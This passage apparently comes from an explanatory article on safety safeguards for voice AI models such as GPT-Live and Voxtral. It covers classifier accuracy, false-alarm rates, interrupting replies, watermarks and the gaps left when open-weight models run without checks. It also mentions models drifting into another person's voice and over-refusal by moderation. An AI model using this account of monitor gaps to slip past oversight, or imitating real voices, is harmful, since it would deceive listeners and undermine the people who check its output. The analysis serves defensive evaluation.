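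A company could avoid this by holding back the model's audio until a check is complete. But Agora measured a typical delay of 1.1 seconds before GPT-Live's first sound, and another 2.4 seconds would more than triple it. Users would lose much of the benefit of a full-duplex model. A delay that long would hardly matter in a text chat. A text app could also remove an unsafe sentence from the screen, which a voice app can't do once the user has heard the sentence.

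### Classifiers that listen to the sound

Some problems leave no trace in a transcript. The clearest example is a model that slips into another person's voice, which OpenAI's voice classifier for GPT-4o is meant to catch. Two measures describe its accuracy:

Recall = deviations caught / all deviations

Precision = correct alarms / all alarms

OpenAI reports that the classifier caught every deviation in the test (a recall of 1.0). Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so four or five of every 100 alarms were false. OpenAI warned that its moderation might cause more unnecessary refusals outside English.

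False alarms could be much more common in real use than a precision of 0.96 suggests, because precision depends on the share of samples that contain deviations. If half of the test samples contained one, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 4% of normal samples. At that error rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, the classifier would end about 42 normal conversations for each one it correctly stopped. OpenAI did not publish the mix of test samples, and the true error rate may be far lower.

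The voice classifier has an easier task than a classifier that detects distress or whether a speaker is a child. It can compare the model's speech with the selected voice, regardless of what the model is saying. A classifier for distress or age has no such exact reference and must work on unfamiliar speakers, over poor microphones, with other people in the room. It would catch cues that a transcript loses, but it would require more computation and raise false alarms about people's age or state of mind. OpenAI does not report whether GPT-Live's safeguards include such classifiers, or how accurate they are.

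### Interrupting the reply

When a check finds something potentially unsafe, the GPT-Live system can take several steps, from least to most severe: steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text, and end the conversation in higher-risk cases. OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing self-harm support, including information about crisis helplines, for voice conversations.

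These options fail in different ways. Steering is the least disruptive, but it relies on the same model that was about to give the unsafe answer. Text on a screen is useless to someone who is driving or blind, which is a good reason to add a spoken message. Ending the call reliably stops the model, but it may cut off someone in distress.

Even a very accurate check will interrupt many harmless conversations if it runs often enough. Take a ten-minute conversation with 40 exchanges, in which the system checks each message from the user and each reply. If a check is wrong once in 1,000 times, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

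1 − 0.999^80 = 7.7%

With one error in 10,000 checks, the chance falls to 0.8%. A full-duplex system has no fixed turns, so it may check much more often than once per message and would then need an even lower error rate. This is a strong reason to respond mildly to a first alarm and to require repeated or more serious evidence before ending a call. OpenAI has not published false-alarm rates for GPT-Live's live checks or how long they take to act.

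### Accounts, voices and watermarks

Some safeguards work across conversations. OpenAI applies the same monitoring, review and enforcement to GPT-Live as to its text models. It can act against users who repeatedly try to misuse the system, which may also give them worse service. These measures do not delay replies, and they can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. However, they do not protect the first victim, and a mistaken suspension is serious for someone who relies on speech because they cannot type.

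Enforcement also requires an account that belongs to the person speaking. Parents can decide whether a teenager may use ChatGPT Voice, but only if the teenager has a linked account and uses it. Someone who calls a telephone service built with GPT-Live-1 may have no OpenAI account. OpenAI can suspend the business that runs the line, but the business has to deal with an abusive caller.

Fixed voices prevent a different kind of abuse. ChatGPT offers nine preset voices, and its safeguards are meant to stop it from imitating a real person, such as a user's relative. These limits don't prevent fraud that works in any pleasant voice, such as a call claiming to be from a bank. They also rule out some good uses, such as giving a person who is losing the ability to speak an assistant that sounds like them. The limits are looser outside ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers custom voices to developers.

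Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a SynthID watermark, both in ChatGPT and in products built on OpenAI's service. SynthID, a technique from Google DeepMind, adds a signal that software can detect but people cannot hear. OpenAI offers a public tool that checks audio files for the watermark, and it lets organisations build the check into their own systems. A newsroom could use the tool to check a leaked recording of a politician, or a bank could use it to check a recorded call.

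A watermark doesn't restrict what the model can say, so it causes no refusals. It helps only someone who has a recording and a reason to check it, and a frightened person on the phone usually doesn't have both. A missing watermark doesn't prove that audio is genuine, because the audio could come from another company's model or have lost the watermark in later processing.

### What other developers publish

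OpenAI's cards are incomplete, but Savoldi and colleagues found that the documentation of most speech models contains no safety tests. Google's model cards for the Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 families have generally reported automated safety results as changes from an earlier model. These figures show whether a model improved by Google's own measure, but not how often it fails, and readers cannot compare them with an OpenAI score such as 0.97. Mistral's paper on Voxtral reports results for transcription, translation and question answering, but none for refusing harmful requests.

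Outside tests such as RedVox partly fill the gap for Mistral's model, Voxtral. Researchers can download Voxtral, repeat those tests and examine the model's internal activity, which they cannot do with GPT-Live. Outsiders can see the final answers that OpenAI's products give, but they depend on the company for almost all other information.

### When anyone can run the model

The safeguards around an open-weight model depend on whoever operates it. The table shows what happens to each safeguard when someone downloads the model and runs it on their own machine.

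| Safeguard | After download |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Remains in the model, but further training can weaken it |
| Transcript checks | Absent unless the operator adds a recogniser and a text classifier |
| Classifiers that listen | Absent unless the operator adds them |
| Interrupting a reply | Absent unless the operator builds it |
| Action against accounts | Absent, because the developer has no account to suspend |
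| Fixed voices | The operator chooses the voice |
| Watermark | Usually optional if a separate program adds it |

Safety training is the only protection that comes with a downloaded open-weight model, so its quality matters more than it does for a hosted model. The developer also cannot repair copies that are already in use. OpenAI can correct a fault in GPT-Live for every ChatGPT user at once, but Mistral can only publish a better version of Voxtral, which people must then install themselves.

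The 2025 Voxtral models answer in text, so an operator who wants spoken replies has to add a speech synthesiser. Any watermark or limits on cloned voices then come from the synthesiser. The operator could also put a text filter between the two programs to check each sentence and, if necessary, block it before it is spoken. One advantage of such a chain of programs, called a cascade, is that the filter works on the exact words of the reply, with no speech-recognition errors.

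Checking the user's words requires a speech recogniser as well as a text classifier, but a recogniser small enough to run on a phone, such as Parakeet, would be sufficient. A hospital could easily afford this and might have better protection than a general product offers, because it could set stricter rules for its own patients and keep their recordings on site. Someone who downloads the model to commit fraud will not install these checks, so the only remaining obstacles will be the model's own refusals and any protections that the telephone network, the bank and the victim have.
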